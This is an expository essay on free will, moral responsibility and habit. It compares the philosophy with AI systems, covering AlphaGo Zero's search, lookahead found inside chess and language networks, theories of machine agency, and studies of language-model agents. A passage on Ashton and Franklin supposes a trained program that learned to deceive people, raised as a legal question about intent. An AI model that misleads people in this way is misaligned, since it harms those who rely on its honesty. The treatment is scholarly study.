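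Kane could agree with all of this and still ask where Luther's reasons came from. In his chapter for Fischer and colleagues, he imagines a world in which God sets everyone's motives and purposes in advance. People there can pursue their aims unhindered, and some of their attempts fail by pure chance, so they sometimes do otherwise than they intended. But they can will only what God has arranged. Kane thinks they lack free will, however sensibly they respond to the reasons they have.

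### Jeff the Jerk

Kane explains responsibility for an act by pointing to earlier free acts, an approach known as tracing. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about determinism rely on it because it explains why a drunk driver is to blame for an accident he was too drunk to avoid. He was in control when he started drinking and could foresee what might happen.

Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that the requirement of foresight causes more trouble than philosophers had noticed. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, quote his example of Jeff, a middle manager who has to tell some long-serving employees that they are losing their jobs. Jeff does it rudely and without a thought for their feelings, because he is a jerk. At 15, he decided that girls preferred boys who behaved like jerks and, after worrying that his friends would laugh at him, deliberately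 set out to become one. He succeeded before the school year ended.

Jeff seems to blame for how he treats the employees. But if his character is now so fixed that he lacks the control responsibility requires, the blame must trace back to his decision at 15. No 15-year-old trying to impress girls could reasonably foresee that he would one day humiliate people while laying them off. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise their account of what people need to know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

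Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control. People can act unreflectively and still be able to act better, and we usually blame jerks because we assume they could have acted better. But even if Jeff could not help himself, they think Vargas describes too narrowly what Jeff had to foresee. Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, though he could not have foreseen those employees or that office, just as the drunk driver doesn't need to foresee which pedestrian he will hit.

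This reply works because Jeff decided to become a jerk. In *More Trouble with Tracing*, Shabo (2014) describes Greg, who made no such decision. Greg joined a new school in seventh grade and, without thinking about it, copied the sneers of its most popular pupils. He later outgrew the sneering but was left unable to see the interests of people he ranked below himself as reasons to act. Years later, his superiors ask him to recommend job cuts in a workforce of 1,200, and he recommends even more than they expected, hoping for a slightly bigger bonus. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life, from his first attempts to fit in to his first real job, and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen this outcome.

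Aristotle would have been less forgiving, since he thought only a completely senseless person could fail to know that acts produce matching states of character. But Greg's acts do not match the resulting state very well. Although he knew he was being rude, he had no reason to think that rudeness would leave him blind to other people's interests after the rudeness had gone.

Timpe tries to solve the problem by requiring only that people have reason to believe an act might lead to a certain result, even if they aren't consciously thinking of it. How likely the result must be depends on how bad it would be. Timpe imagines two jugglers in a busy station who are equally likely to drop something. One is juggling watches borrowed from passers-by, and the other is juggling glass vials of mustard gas. The woman with the gas should worry much more about dropping something. By the same reasoning, people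 should watch more carefully for habits that could make them abusive parents than for habits that could make them miss deadlines. This strengthens the case against Jeff. It helps less with Greg, because even a low threshold for risk isn't met if he had no sign of the risk.

Shabo suggests a compromise in which blame still requires foresight in cases like drunk driving, but not when a character forms gradually. Greg would then be to blame for the combined effect of many free acts, although he could not have foreseen it at any particular time. But the foresight requirement made it seem fair to blame people for things they can no longer help, so Shabo still has to explain why it is fair to drop that requirement for Greg.

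Others think tracing is unnecessary. According to Flummer (2016), who argues against them in *In Defense of Tracing*, Matt King thinks recklessness or negligence fully explains why a drunk driver is responsible. Andrew Khoury, as Shabo describes him, holds that the consequences of an act matter only as evidence of the attitude behind it, so a reckless driver is equally to blame whether or not he hits anyone. Shabo points out that Khoury's account does not extend to later decisions, such as a drunk man's decision to drive. Luther's refusal was also a decision, and it would be strange to admire the struggles that prepared him for Worms but not what he did there.

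Fischer and Tognazzini think that a theory of responsibility needs tracing to deal with cases like Luther's, but Luther fits their own account rather badly. His vow to become a monk, made in 1505 after a terrifying thunderstorm, was probably his most important choice about what sort of man to be. Yet even on a broad description, what he could foresee then was a life of obedience to the Church. If he is responsible for the refusal only because he foresaw something like it, it is hard to trace his responsibility to the vow. He made many later choices, and by 1520 he could see where he was heading. But most people feel sure that the refusal was his own without knowing about any of those choices, so it is doubtful that tracing explains their confidence.

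### Taking responsibility and identifying with a desire

Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the past a different role. On their theory, people act freely when the mechanism that produces their action is their own and responds moderately well to reasons. A mechanism is a way of producing behaviour, such as deliberation or unreflective habit. People acting from it must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a fairly regular pattern, and in some circumstances they must be able to act on a reason to do something else. Luther seems to meet these conditions, even if nobody at Worms could have given him a reason that would have changed his mind.

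People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see that their choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. This view of themselves must also be appropriately based on evidence. Most people take responsibility in this way while growing up, as parents and others respond to their behavior. The theory is therefore historical, but it does not require people to have built their character by effort. Someone who has taken responsibility for acting from habit can own a habit she never set out to acquire.

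Harry Frankfurt used the idea of guidance to explain when a movement is an action, and he explained separately when a desire belongs to the person who has it. In his original 1971 account, a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that some other desire would move him to act, while a willing addict is glad to want the drug. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict takes it freely, even though his addiction would have made him take it anyway.

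Frankfurt later mentioned Luther as an example of what he called volitional necessity, in which a person cares about something in such a way that he cannot bring himself to act against it. Luther's conscience constrained him, but he had no wish to be free of it, whereas the unwilling addict would gladly lose his craving. For Frankfurt, this difference lies in the structure of the two men's wills when they act, regardless of how that structure came about.

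Gary Watson objected that wanting to have a desire is just another desire. If we can ask whether the first desire is the agent's own, we can ask the same about the second. Rueda Garrido replies that people identify with a whole form of life, and that their habits follow from it. This might explain why a monk's conscience had more authority for Luther than a passing wish to go home safely. Rueda Garrido also thinks that people freely adopt their forms of life, but someone who grew up in one may never have considered another.

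### The same desire with two histories

Suppose two bookkeepers, Anna and Beth, are so attached to honest accounts that neither can bring herself to falsify a figure. Anna used to adjust figures to please her employer, until a colleague took the blame for one of her changes. She then spent years checking herself and owning up to mistakes, and the old temptation has gone. Beth was careless about her accounts until last week, when a neuroscientist secretly gave her, while she was in hospital, the same desire as Anna's and the same understanding of why honest accounts matter. On Monday, each woman's employer asks her to hide a loss. Both refuse, and both truthfully say that they could do no other.

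On Dennett's explanation of Luther, the two refusals are equivalent, because both women see what is wrong with hiding the loss and refuse for that reason. Frankfurt would also treat them alike, as long as Beth is glad to have her new desire. Kane would not, because Anna's desire came from her own struggles, whereas Beth is like someone in the world where God sets people's motives. Fischer and Ravizza would probably agree with Kane about Beth, at least for now, because the neuroscientist gave her a different way of acting from the one she took responsibility for while growing up.

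Beth's refusal is at least an action. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci discusses a manipulator who controls a man's brain so directly that the man cannot adjust or stop what he is doing. Di Nucci thinks such a man is no more an agent than a baton in a policeman's hand. But Beth's neuroscientist has gone home, and she can choose her words, change her mind or leave the room. She is more like the driver in another of Di Nucci's cases, where someone grabs the steering wheel just long enough to take an exit and then lets go. The driver didn't choose the exit, but he is responsible for how he drives afterwards. So the doubt about Beth concerns the desire, not her control over what she does with it.

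In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Taylor (2010) takes the past into account through the agent's own reaction to it. He asks whether she would still identify with her act if she knew everything that caused it. In one of his examples, Samantha walks past a man slumped in a doorway because someone has just told her that she is late. If she learned that this was the reason, she would be shocked and would disown what she did. Taylor concludes that she is not directly responsible for it, although she may meet both Frankfurt's conditions and those of Fischer and Ravizza. He also thinks that many everyday acts have causes like this. Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which reading certain words affected people's behaviour, and later researchers have failed to replicate many such results. But his test does not depend on how common these causes are.

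Anna would pass the test easily. Beth might be horrified by what the neuroscientist did but decide that she would rather be honest, or she might feel that the desire did not belong to her. The test treats these reactions differently, which seems right. But the neuroscientist could also have implanted a tendency to approve of both the desire and the operation. Beth would pass Taylor's test and Frankfurt's because someone had arranged it. Fischer and Ravizza can explain what is wrong here, since they require people's view of themselves to rest on evidence.

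This does not mean that a desire has to come from effort to be a person's own. Clara, a third bookkeeper, grew up with scrupulous parents and has never felt tempted to falsify anything. Kane observes that when people learn about a criminal's terrible childhood, they shift some of the blame to those who mistreated him. Perhaps some of the credit for Clara's honesty belongs to her parents in the same way. Anna deserves credit for becoming honest that Clara does not. But hardly anyone would say that Clara's honesty is not her own, or that Anna's refusal on Monday is more her own than Clara's would be.

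Clara could take part in her upbringing. She could ask her parents why accounts mattered, see what happened when people lied, and rebel at 16 if their answers did not satisfy her. The neuroscientist gave Beth no such opportunity. If that is what is wrong with the implanted desire, Beth could put much of it right. Suppose she finds out about the operation, spends some months considering whether to have it reversed, and decides against it. She would still not have built the desire by effort, as Anna did, but she would have had a chance to reject it.

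## A Go program with and without search

Nobody can switch off Anna's thinking on Monday to see whether the honesty she built up over the years would be enough to make her refuse, but engineers can run a similar test on a program that plays Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, chose its moves by combining a trained neural network with a search through possible continuations. DeepMind also had the network play without the search. The program is old by AI standards, but it remains an unusually clear case because almost everything it learned is in the network, while the search takes place only when it is choosing a move.

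### How the program learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to control more of it than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone, without any human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability, p, for each possible move and a number, v, between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win.

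The search starts from these suggestions. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for every move. Each simulation followed a line of play until it came to a position the search had not yet examined, and the network evaluated that position. The search then updated Q, the average evaluation of the positions beyond each move, for every move along the line. In choosing which line to follow, it took the move with the highest total of Q and a bonus

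U = k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, and k is a constant. At first the bonus leads the search towards moves the network favours. As the visits add up, Q matters more, and a move that the network rated poorly can overtake the others.

The share of visits that each move received, π, is usually a better guide to the best move than p. AlphaGo Zero played its moves according to these shares, and its network then learned from the finished games by reducing

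l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Minimizing the first term makes v a better forecast of the result, and minimizing the second makes p more like π. The third term is a small penalty on large values of the network's weights, θ.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.1 and a third move 0.3. The search looks further ahead and gives 75% of its visits to B, 19% to A and 6% to the third move. The second term is then about 1.9. If training made the network's probabilities match these shares, the term would fall to about 0.7, the lowest value possible for these visits. The search would then start from B the next time a similar position came up.

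Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, a DeepMind post, that each round improved the program a little, and the stronger program then produced better games to learn from. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

This is much like Rafal Bogacz's model of habit, in which a habit system learns to copy the choices of a goal-directed one. AlphaGo Zero's network copied the search's choices and also learned a cached value for each position. The stored effort it used in one game came from searches that had directed its play in earlier games.

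### How much the search added

DeepMind later trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games, and entered it in a tournament with and without search. The programs had five seconds for each move. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the network alone, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. On the usual formula, the weaker player's expected score is

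1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400))

For a difference of 2,130 points, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 211,000. (The paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, but that would make a 200-point lead worth a 62% chance of winning, and the paper gives 75%.) Nobody played enough games to check such a small chance. The figure is extrapolated from results against opponents of intermediate strength, and it mainly shows that the network had no realistic chance against the full program.

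The network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 and used search and 176 graphics processors. By the same formula, AlphaGo Zero's network would score about 37% against it with no lookahead except any that might occur inside the network.

The 2,130-point difference measures what this amount of search added to this network. It does not mean that search supplied 2,130 points of the program's strength and training the other 3,055, mainly because the search depends on the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. With an untrained network, 1,600 simulations would explore mostly at random. The zero point of an Elo scale is also arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful.

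### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training and search can replace each other. He used AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He then had networks from different stages of training play on a 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

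With ten times as much computing in training, an agent could play at the same level with about a fifteenth as much computing in search. An agent that had needed to examine 150 positions would then need only about 10. More training can't reduce the search below a single position.

Jones was surprised that computing during training and computing during search could replace each other so easily, because he had thought that search needed much less. He later decided that the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. But a program trains once and searches at every move. Suppose that the original training took as much computing as the search for 1,000 moves. Training for ten times as long would add the equivalent of another 9,000 moves, but would cut the computing for each later move by fourteen fifteenths,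 so it would save computing overall after about 9,600 moves. For a similar reason, learning a route by heart makes more sense for a commuter than for a tourist who will drive it once.

Jones measured the rate of exchange in one small game, which the best agents played perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work in which playing strength also rose predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but that work concerned training and network size, and the paper relies on Jones for the exchange with search. There is little reason to expect the figure of fifteen to hold in Go or chess.

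### Chess from a single look

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put the results of a search into a network directly. They took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained networks to predict these estimates. To play, a network rates each legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating, without exploring any replies.

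The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. It could not have done this by memory, since nearly every game soon reaches a new position. In a tournament against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The same tournament included two programs that had learned from their own games, and each played both with and without search.

| Program | Network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
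|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | not tested |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's network would score about 2% against the full program, and Leela's about 4%. These gaps are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, but the games differ, and AlphaGo Zero had time for far more than 400 simulations.

Chess networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a stronger network for Leela that can play without search. With this network and search, Leela outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments. The strongest chess programs still use search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had a rating of 3652 in April 2026 and Leela had 3444. These ratings are on a different scale from those in the tournament above.

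A well-trained network can nevertheless match a weaker one that searches. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that the program ChessLFM gained about 310 points by looking three moves deep, but took 30 times as long over each move. Two networks that had learned from games still beat the searching version slightly more often than not, without searching themselves.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because their ratings depend so much on the opponents. It also notes that imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one. A player can safely enter a complicated position if it can search again on the next move, but a network that copies the first move and then plays on without search may soon blunder. The paper suggests letting the network play without search and rewarding it for its results. Habits that people copy from careful deliberation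 might have the same weakness if the copied step only makes sense for someone who will keep deliberating.

### Learning how and when to plan

Training can also change how a program searches. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) built a controller for simulated tasks such as moving a robot arm. The controller proposes a plan, uses a model of the environment to predict the results, and revises the plan three times in ways it learned in training. It makes 20 predictions with the model to produce one plan, compared with 45,000 for a standard search. It was between 3 and 49 times faster than the search and succeeded more often in all four environments.

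The controller still works out the consequences of its plan before acting, so its behaviour is not just a stored response. But its skill at revising plans is stored effort. The researchers also found that bad training could spoil the planning. If a controller learned to reach its goal at the end of each plan, but made a new plan after every few movements, it kept postponing its arrival and sometimes never reached the goal.

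In Labiosa and Hanna (2026), *When to Plan*, a program learns whether to act at once on a suggestion from a group of four trained networks or spend time planning several steps ahead. It receives a measure of the networks' uncertainty, its distance from the goal and its recent choices. In a box-pushing task, it took 24.3 units of time on average, including planning, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy. Without the measure of uncertainty, its average rose to 73.9.

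This is close to the proposal by Daw and colleagues that animals rely on whichever estimate is more certain. It also suggests an answer to the worry that working out whether to plan would itself require planning, because another trained network, which does no searching, controls when the program plans. In a further experiment, the fast networks kept learning from the planner's actions, and the program gradually stopped planning.

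That was sensible because the tasks stayed the same and the planner had a perfect model of them. The result might be worse if a familiar situation called for something new. The junction looked the same as always to the driver on the Thursday, so a measure of uncertainty about familiar surroundings would not have prompted him to think.

The same experiments show that planning and control do not always go together. Once the program chose a plan, it carried out every step without checking whether things were going as expected. When Labiosa and Hanna made some of its movements go wrong at random, it learned to make far fewer long plans, and the share of immediate actions rose from about 45% to 70%. Acting directly on the network's output let it respond to each new situation. In Frankfurt's terms, the program may have guided its movements better when it was not planning. AlphaGo Zero's network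 can also respond to an unexpected move without any search, because it receives the new position as input as soon as the opponent has played.

### Looking ahead inside the network

Turning off AlphaGo Zero's search stops it from building a tree of positions, but the network may still look ahead when it chooses a move. The larger network had about 80 layers, and each can use the results of the one before, so the layers could do some of the work of a search.

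The best evidence that this happens in a game-playing network comes from Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Erik Jenner and colleagues examined chess puzzles with one clearly winning line. In such a line, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner's team looked for signs that the network already took that third move into account when it chose the first.

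They began with activation patching. They changed a position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and recorded the network's activity. They then gave the network the original position but, at one layer, replaced the activity for a single square with what they had recorded. If this made the network less likely to choose the correct move, the original activity on that square must have contributed to the choice. Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect, although no piece was about to move there.

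Leela also has components called attention heads, which pass information between squares. One of them passed information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. When the researchers blocked only that connection, the network often became much less likely to choose the correct first move. They also trained a simple program, called a probe, to identify the third move from the network's activity, and the probe was correct in up to about 90% of puzzles. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the two interventions are stronger evidence that the network relied on the future move.

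Other researchers have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thomas Bush and colleagues and a later one by Taufeeque and colleagues, and say that the circuits these teams identified affect what the networks do. Bush's team studied planning that emerged from model-free reinforcement learning, in which the program is not given a model to plan with. "Model-free" therefore describes how a program learns and does not rule out planning once it is trained.

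The evidence from Leela is narrower than the word "planning" may suggest. Jenner's team selected tactical puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead, and they traced a single winning line. AlphaGo Zero's outer search compares continuations, but a player may represent one good continuation without having compared it with others. We also can't infer from these results what AlphaGo Zero's own network did. But given these results, we can't simply take that network's rating of 3,055 as the strength of habit without foresight.

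### Finding the right move and playing another

Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues found the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers by cancelling the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 such cases, which they call forgotten puzzles.

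The program was still looking ahead in these puzzles. Repeating the earlier tests on them produced much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. In one puzzle, blocking a single connection between two squares reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so information about the future was still supporting that move, though not enough for the program to choose it.

Most of the correct moves were part of a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the correct moves in the last layers. To test this, they altered activity at a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change produced 519 new solutions and 129 new mistakes.

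These mistakes show that the preference for safety is often useful. The researchers didn't establish exactly how the last layers apply it, and they intervened in only one network. Still, the network resembles the overtrained rats that became sensitive to the value of food again when researchers disabled part of their prefrontal cortex. In both, the knowledge needed for a better choice was present but did not control behaviour until someone intervened.

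Given enough time, Leela's outer search could also solve many of the forgotten puzzles. So the search corrected a learned tendency that had overridden the network's own looking ahead. Asking whether the program "plans" with its search turned off is therefore too simple. We would need to know whether it looks ahead in a given position and, if so, whether that affects the move.

### What if the goal of the game changed?

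Computer scientists call a method model-based if it uses a model of the environment to predict what will happen, and model-free if it relies only on what it has learned from experience. One could identify goal-directed behaviour with model-based methods and habit with model-free ones. On this view, AlphaGo Zero's network alone is habitual, but the full program is goal-directed because its search uses the rules of Go to work out which position each move leads to.

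AlphaGo Zero would look habitual for most of a game under outcome devaluation, the psychologists' test, even though it searches before every move. Suppose the organisers of a match announce that the player with less territory will win, and the programmers change the scoring rule in the program's search without retraining its network. In the opening, the simulations stop long before the end of the game, so nearly every evaluation comes from the network, which learned to forecast winners under the old rule. The program would therefore keep surrounding territory. The new rule would not have much effect until near the end, when the simulations reached finished games.

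If the rules suddenly allowed a new kind of capture, AlphaGo Zero's search would immediately use the new rule to work out the resulting positions. The program therefore adjusts quickly to changes in what its moves bring about, but slowly to changes in what those results are worth. A rat using the successor representation would do the opposite, so calling both "goal-directed" or both "habitual" would hide the difference.

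A program can also lack a goal in more than one way. Two programs could play noughts and crosses identically, one by working through every continuation and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the table came from long practice at the game, using it would be something like a habit. If someone had filled it in at random, nothing in its history would connect its moves with winning. Using either table involves no looking ahead, so the difference between them must lie in how they were made.

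### Butlin on agency and search

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that that history makes something an agent. In his view, an agent must have learned to produce different outputs in response to different inputs, and this learning must have been sensitive to instrumental value. This means that the effects of its outputs on its later inputs influenced what it learned, and that the learning process served to improve its results over a series of steps.

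On Butlin's account, a program that learns a video game by reinforcement is an agent because it can learn to make a move that earns nothing now but leads to a high score later. He thinks it is still an agent after training ends and it can no longer learn, since its actions still come from that training. A program that learns to label photographs is not an agent, because during training it receives the right answer for each picture and its own answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. A program that only plans, using a model its programmers wrote, is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

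So Butlin makes past learning necessary for agency and search optional. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learners can meet the conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to search ahead are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. AlphaGo Zero would then be an agent with or without search, but with search it could also act for reasons. If the way Leela's network looks ahead internally counts as search with a model, the network alone may sometimes act for reasons too, though presumably not when it finds the winning move and then plays a safer one.

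The historical condition has some odd consequences. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, their largest network and Leela's network were rated almost equally, at 2299 and 2292. Yet their network learned by copying Stockfish's estimates, and Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it merely learned to mimic good behaviour through supervised training. Leela's network also learned by matching the choices of a search, one position at a time, but it seems to differ because those choices came from games played by earlier versions of Leela. If engineers trained a new network on the same games, it could play in the same way but might not be an agent, because its own moves would have played no part in its training.

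Butlin could reply that in Leela's case the learner is the whole program, which kept improving over many versions from the results of its own play. That reply is reasonable and fits AlphaGo Zero's training loop well. But it makes a network's status depend on where we draw the boundaries of the learner, and the network's present behaviour cannot help us draw them.

He accepts that two systems with the same dispositions can differ in this way. He says a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This is a stronger claim than Kane or Fischer and Ravizza need to make about Beth, the bookkeeper with the implanted desire. They can doubt that her honesty is her own and still accept that she is acting when she refuses to hide the loss.

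An alternative is to base agency on what happens just before an act, such as reasoning about the options. Butlin objects that this would not distinguish the photograph labeller from the program that learned a video game, because neither does much reasoning at that point. The work on Leela and Sokoban weakens this objection by showing that a network can look ahead without any visible search. A defender of the alternative could say that a game-playing network is an agent if it looks ahead, and that a photograph labeller is not an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which the essential property of agents is the ability to model what different actions would bring about. AlphaGo Zero passes this test with its search turned on. Whether it passes with the search off is unknown, because nobody has done the necessary experiments on its network. The test would also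 exclude any simple reinforcement learner without such a model, even one that Butlin counts as an agent.

### Intent without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, go beyond Butlin's minimal agency by arguing that a program can have intentions without planning. They are interested partly in the law, which often defines wrongs such as deception by intent. If only planners had intentions, a program that had learned by trial and error to mislead people could never deceive anyone in the legal sense.

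Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They suggest that a program's reward function can stand in for the want. Training made the program more likely to choose acts that had led to the rewarded result, and they think this might stand in for the belief.

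They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because a program without a model cannot predict what its act will do. They also consider Duff's test of failure, on which people intend an effect if they would consider the act a failure without it. A program that estimates how well things are going could meet a version of this test if its estimate fell when the result did not come about. AlphaGo Zero's network produces such an estimate, v, which would drop after a bad move. But when the network plays alone, it chooses the most probable move, so the drop in v would not affect its next move.

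Ashton and Franklin conclude that such programs may have intentions only when we consider them together with the environment in which they learned. This is a large concession because Duff's definition concerns a person's state of mind when she acts, and the training environment may no longer exist when the program acts. That environment may explain why the program has a certain tendency without showing that the program now has any aim.

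The overtrained rat is a good test of Ashton and Franklin's view, because its training seems to give it the intention of getting food, but it now refuses to eat any. It would be strange to say that the rat still intends to get the pellets merely because it once learned to press for them. Ashton and Franklin could answer that the rat no longer has the desire that Duff's definition requires, whereas a program's reward function stays the same. But the program's supposed intention would then depend on a reward that it stops receiving when training ends, and that its programmers could then delete without changing any of its moves.

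## A language model agent on a long task

AlphaGo Zero had only one goal, and giving it another would have meant reprogramming and retraining it, but anyone can give a language model agent a new goal by typing a sentence. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and produces a probability for every word, or part of a word, that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To make an agent, developers add software that carries out commands the network writes, such as opening a file, and adds the results to the text.

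Suppose Priya runs a website where customers download their invoices, and the downloads fail for anyone with an accented letter in their name. She asks an agent to fix the fault without touching the code that handles payments. The agent searches the files and writes a plan to reproduce the fault, find the cause, correct it and test the result. After the agent has worked for an hour and run 60 commands, Priya tells it that the company will email invoices from now on and asks it to delete the download page instead. The repair is now worthless, as the pellets were to the rats that had fallen ill. Whether the agent stops working on it depends on what has been driving its work for the past hour.

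### Weights, instructions and a written plan

Training set the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and they usually don't change while the agent works. The weights hold what the network learned about programming and accents, along with tendencies such as running tests after a change. The text contains Priya's instructions, the plan and the results of every command. If the software erased that text, the agent would have nothing left from the past hour except the files it had changed.

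When the agent writes its plan, it exercises present direction, since it is choosing means to a goal. By the sixtieth command, the plan is stored effort, an earlier decision that shapes what the agent does next unless something leads it to revise the plan. Bratman's traveller relies on her decision to fly to Boston in much the same way.

When a command finishes, the software starts the next step by running the network again, but the text determines what that step will be. After a failed test, the agent may look up the faulty line because its plan mentions finding the cause, or simply because programmers in its training texts usually did that next. The weights supply the details of each command, much as practice supplies the movements of the woman locking her door. The agent can correct a mistake only if information about it reaches the text, so it won't learn that a repair has failed unless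 it runs the test and gets an error message.

Agents often fail to check their situation before acting. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning puzzles written in ordinary language, using a hidden formal model to check every step. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable puzzles when it had to write the whole plan in advance. When agents could act one step at a time and inspect the situation as they went, none solved more than 40%. Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could still have written a complete plan first and then carried it out. But the agents changed things far more often than they checked them, and most failed runs ended when an agent tried something impossible at that point.

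A single impossible action ended the run, so these agents couldn't recover as a coding agent might after an error message. The models also included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was far from the best available by 2026. Still, the agents could check but mostly didn't. When a puzzle had no solution, they recognised this in fewer than 10% of runs.

### Planning a rhyme

A network may also plan without writing anything down, as Leela's network does when it takes a later chess move into account. In the best-known example from a language model, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They traced the network's activity and found that it already represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

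When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also added activity for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it, so the line usually still made sense. The researchers found activity for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed it in the others, or the model may not always plan.

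In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in three families of open models. A probe could identify the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the end of the first line, and did so better in larger models. But when they replaced that activity to test whether the models relied on it, only Gemma-3-27B did. The others apparently carried information about the rhyme without using it at that point.

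*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition of planning, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word helps produce both that word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first rather than "a". Some models met this definition in simple cases. With couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

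These plans cover a few words, whereas the repair takes 60 commands, so Priya's agent probably depends much more on the plan it wrote down. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how written reasoning relates to internal planning by having an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, cross a grid one square at a time. Before the model reasoned in writing, probes could find a rough map of the grid and several upcoming moves in its internal activity. Afterwards, the activity carried less information about the map and more about the next move.

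They also tested what the agent did with a useless object. In one grid, the agent needed a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key every time. In another, with no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Nobody had rewarded it for fetching keys in that grid, so this isn't quite the same as a rat pressing a lever for food it doesn't want. Perhaps keys nearly always matter in the games that its training texts described. But the instructions explained what the key symbol meant, so the agent may also have inferred that it needed one.

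### Ability without effort

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They score it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

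where each result is an average over many attempts. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random would give 15 cm on average, and a model that measured the blocks as well as it could would reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75 (1.5/2). A clumsy model can still score 1 by doing as well as its abilities allow.

In the experiment, eight models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was slightly off, so repeating them improved accuracy. Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by giving it that job alone. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't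 use its full ability.

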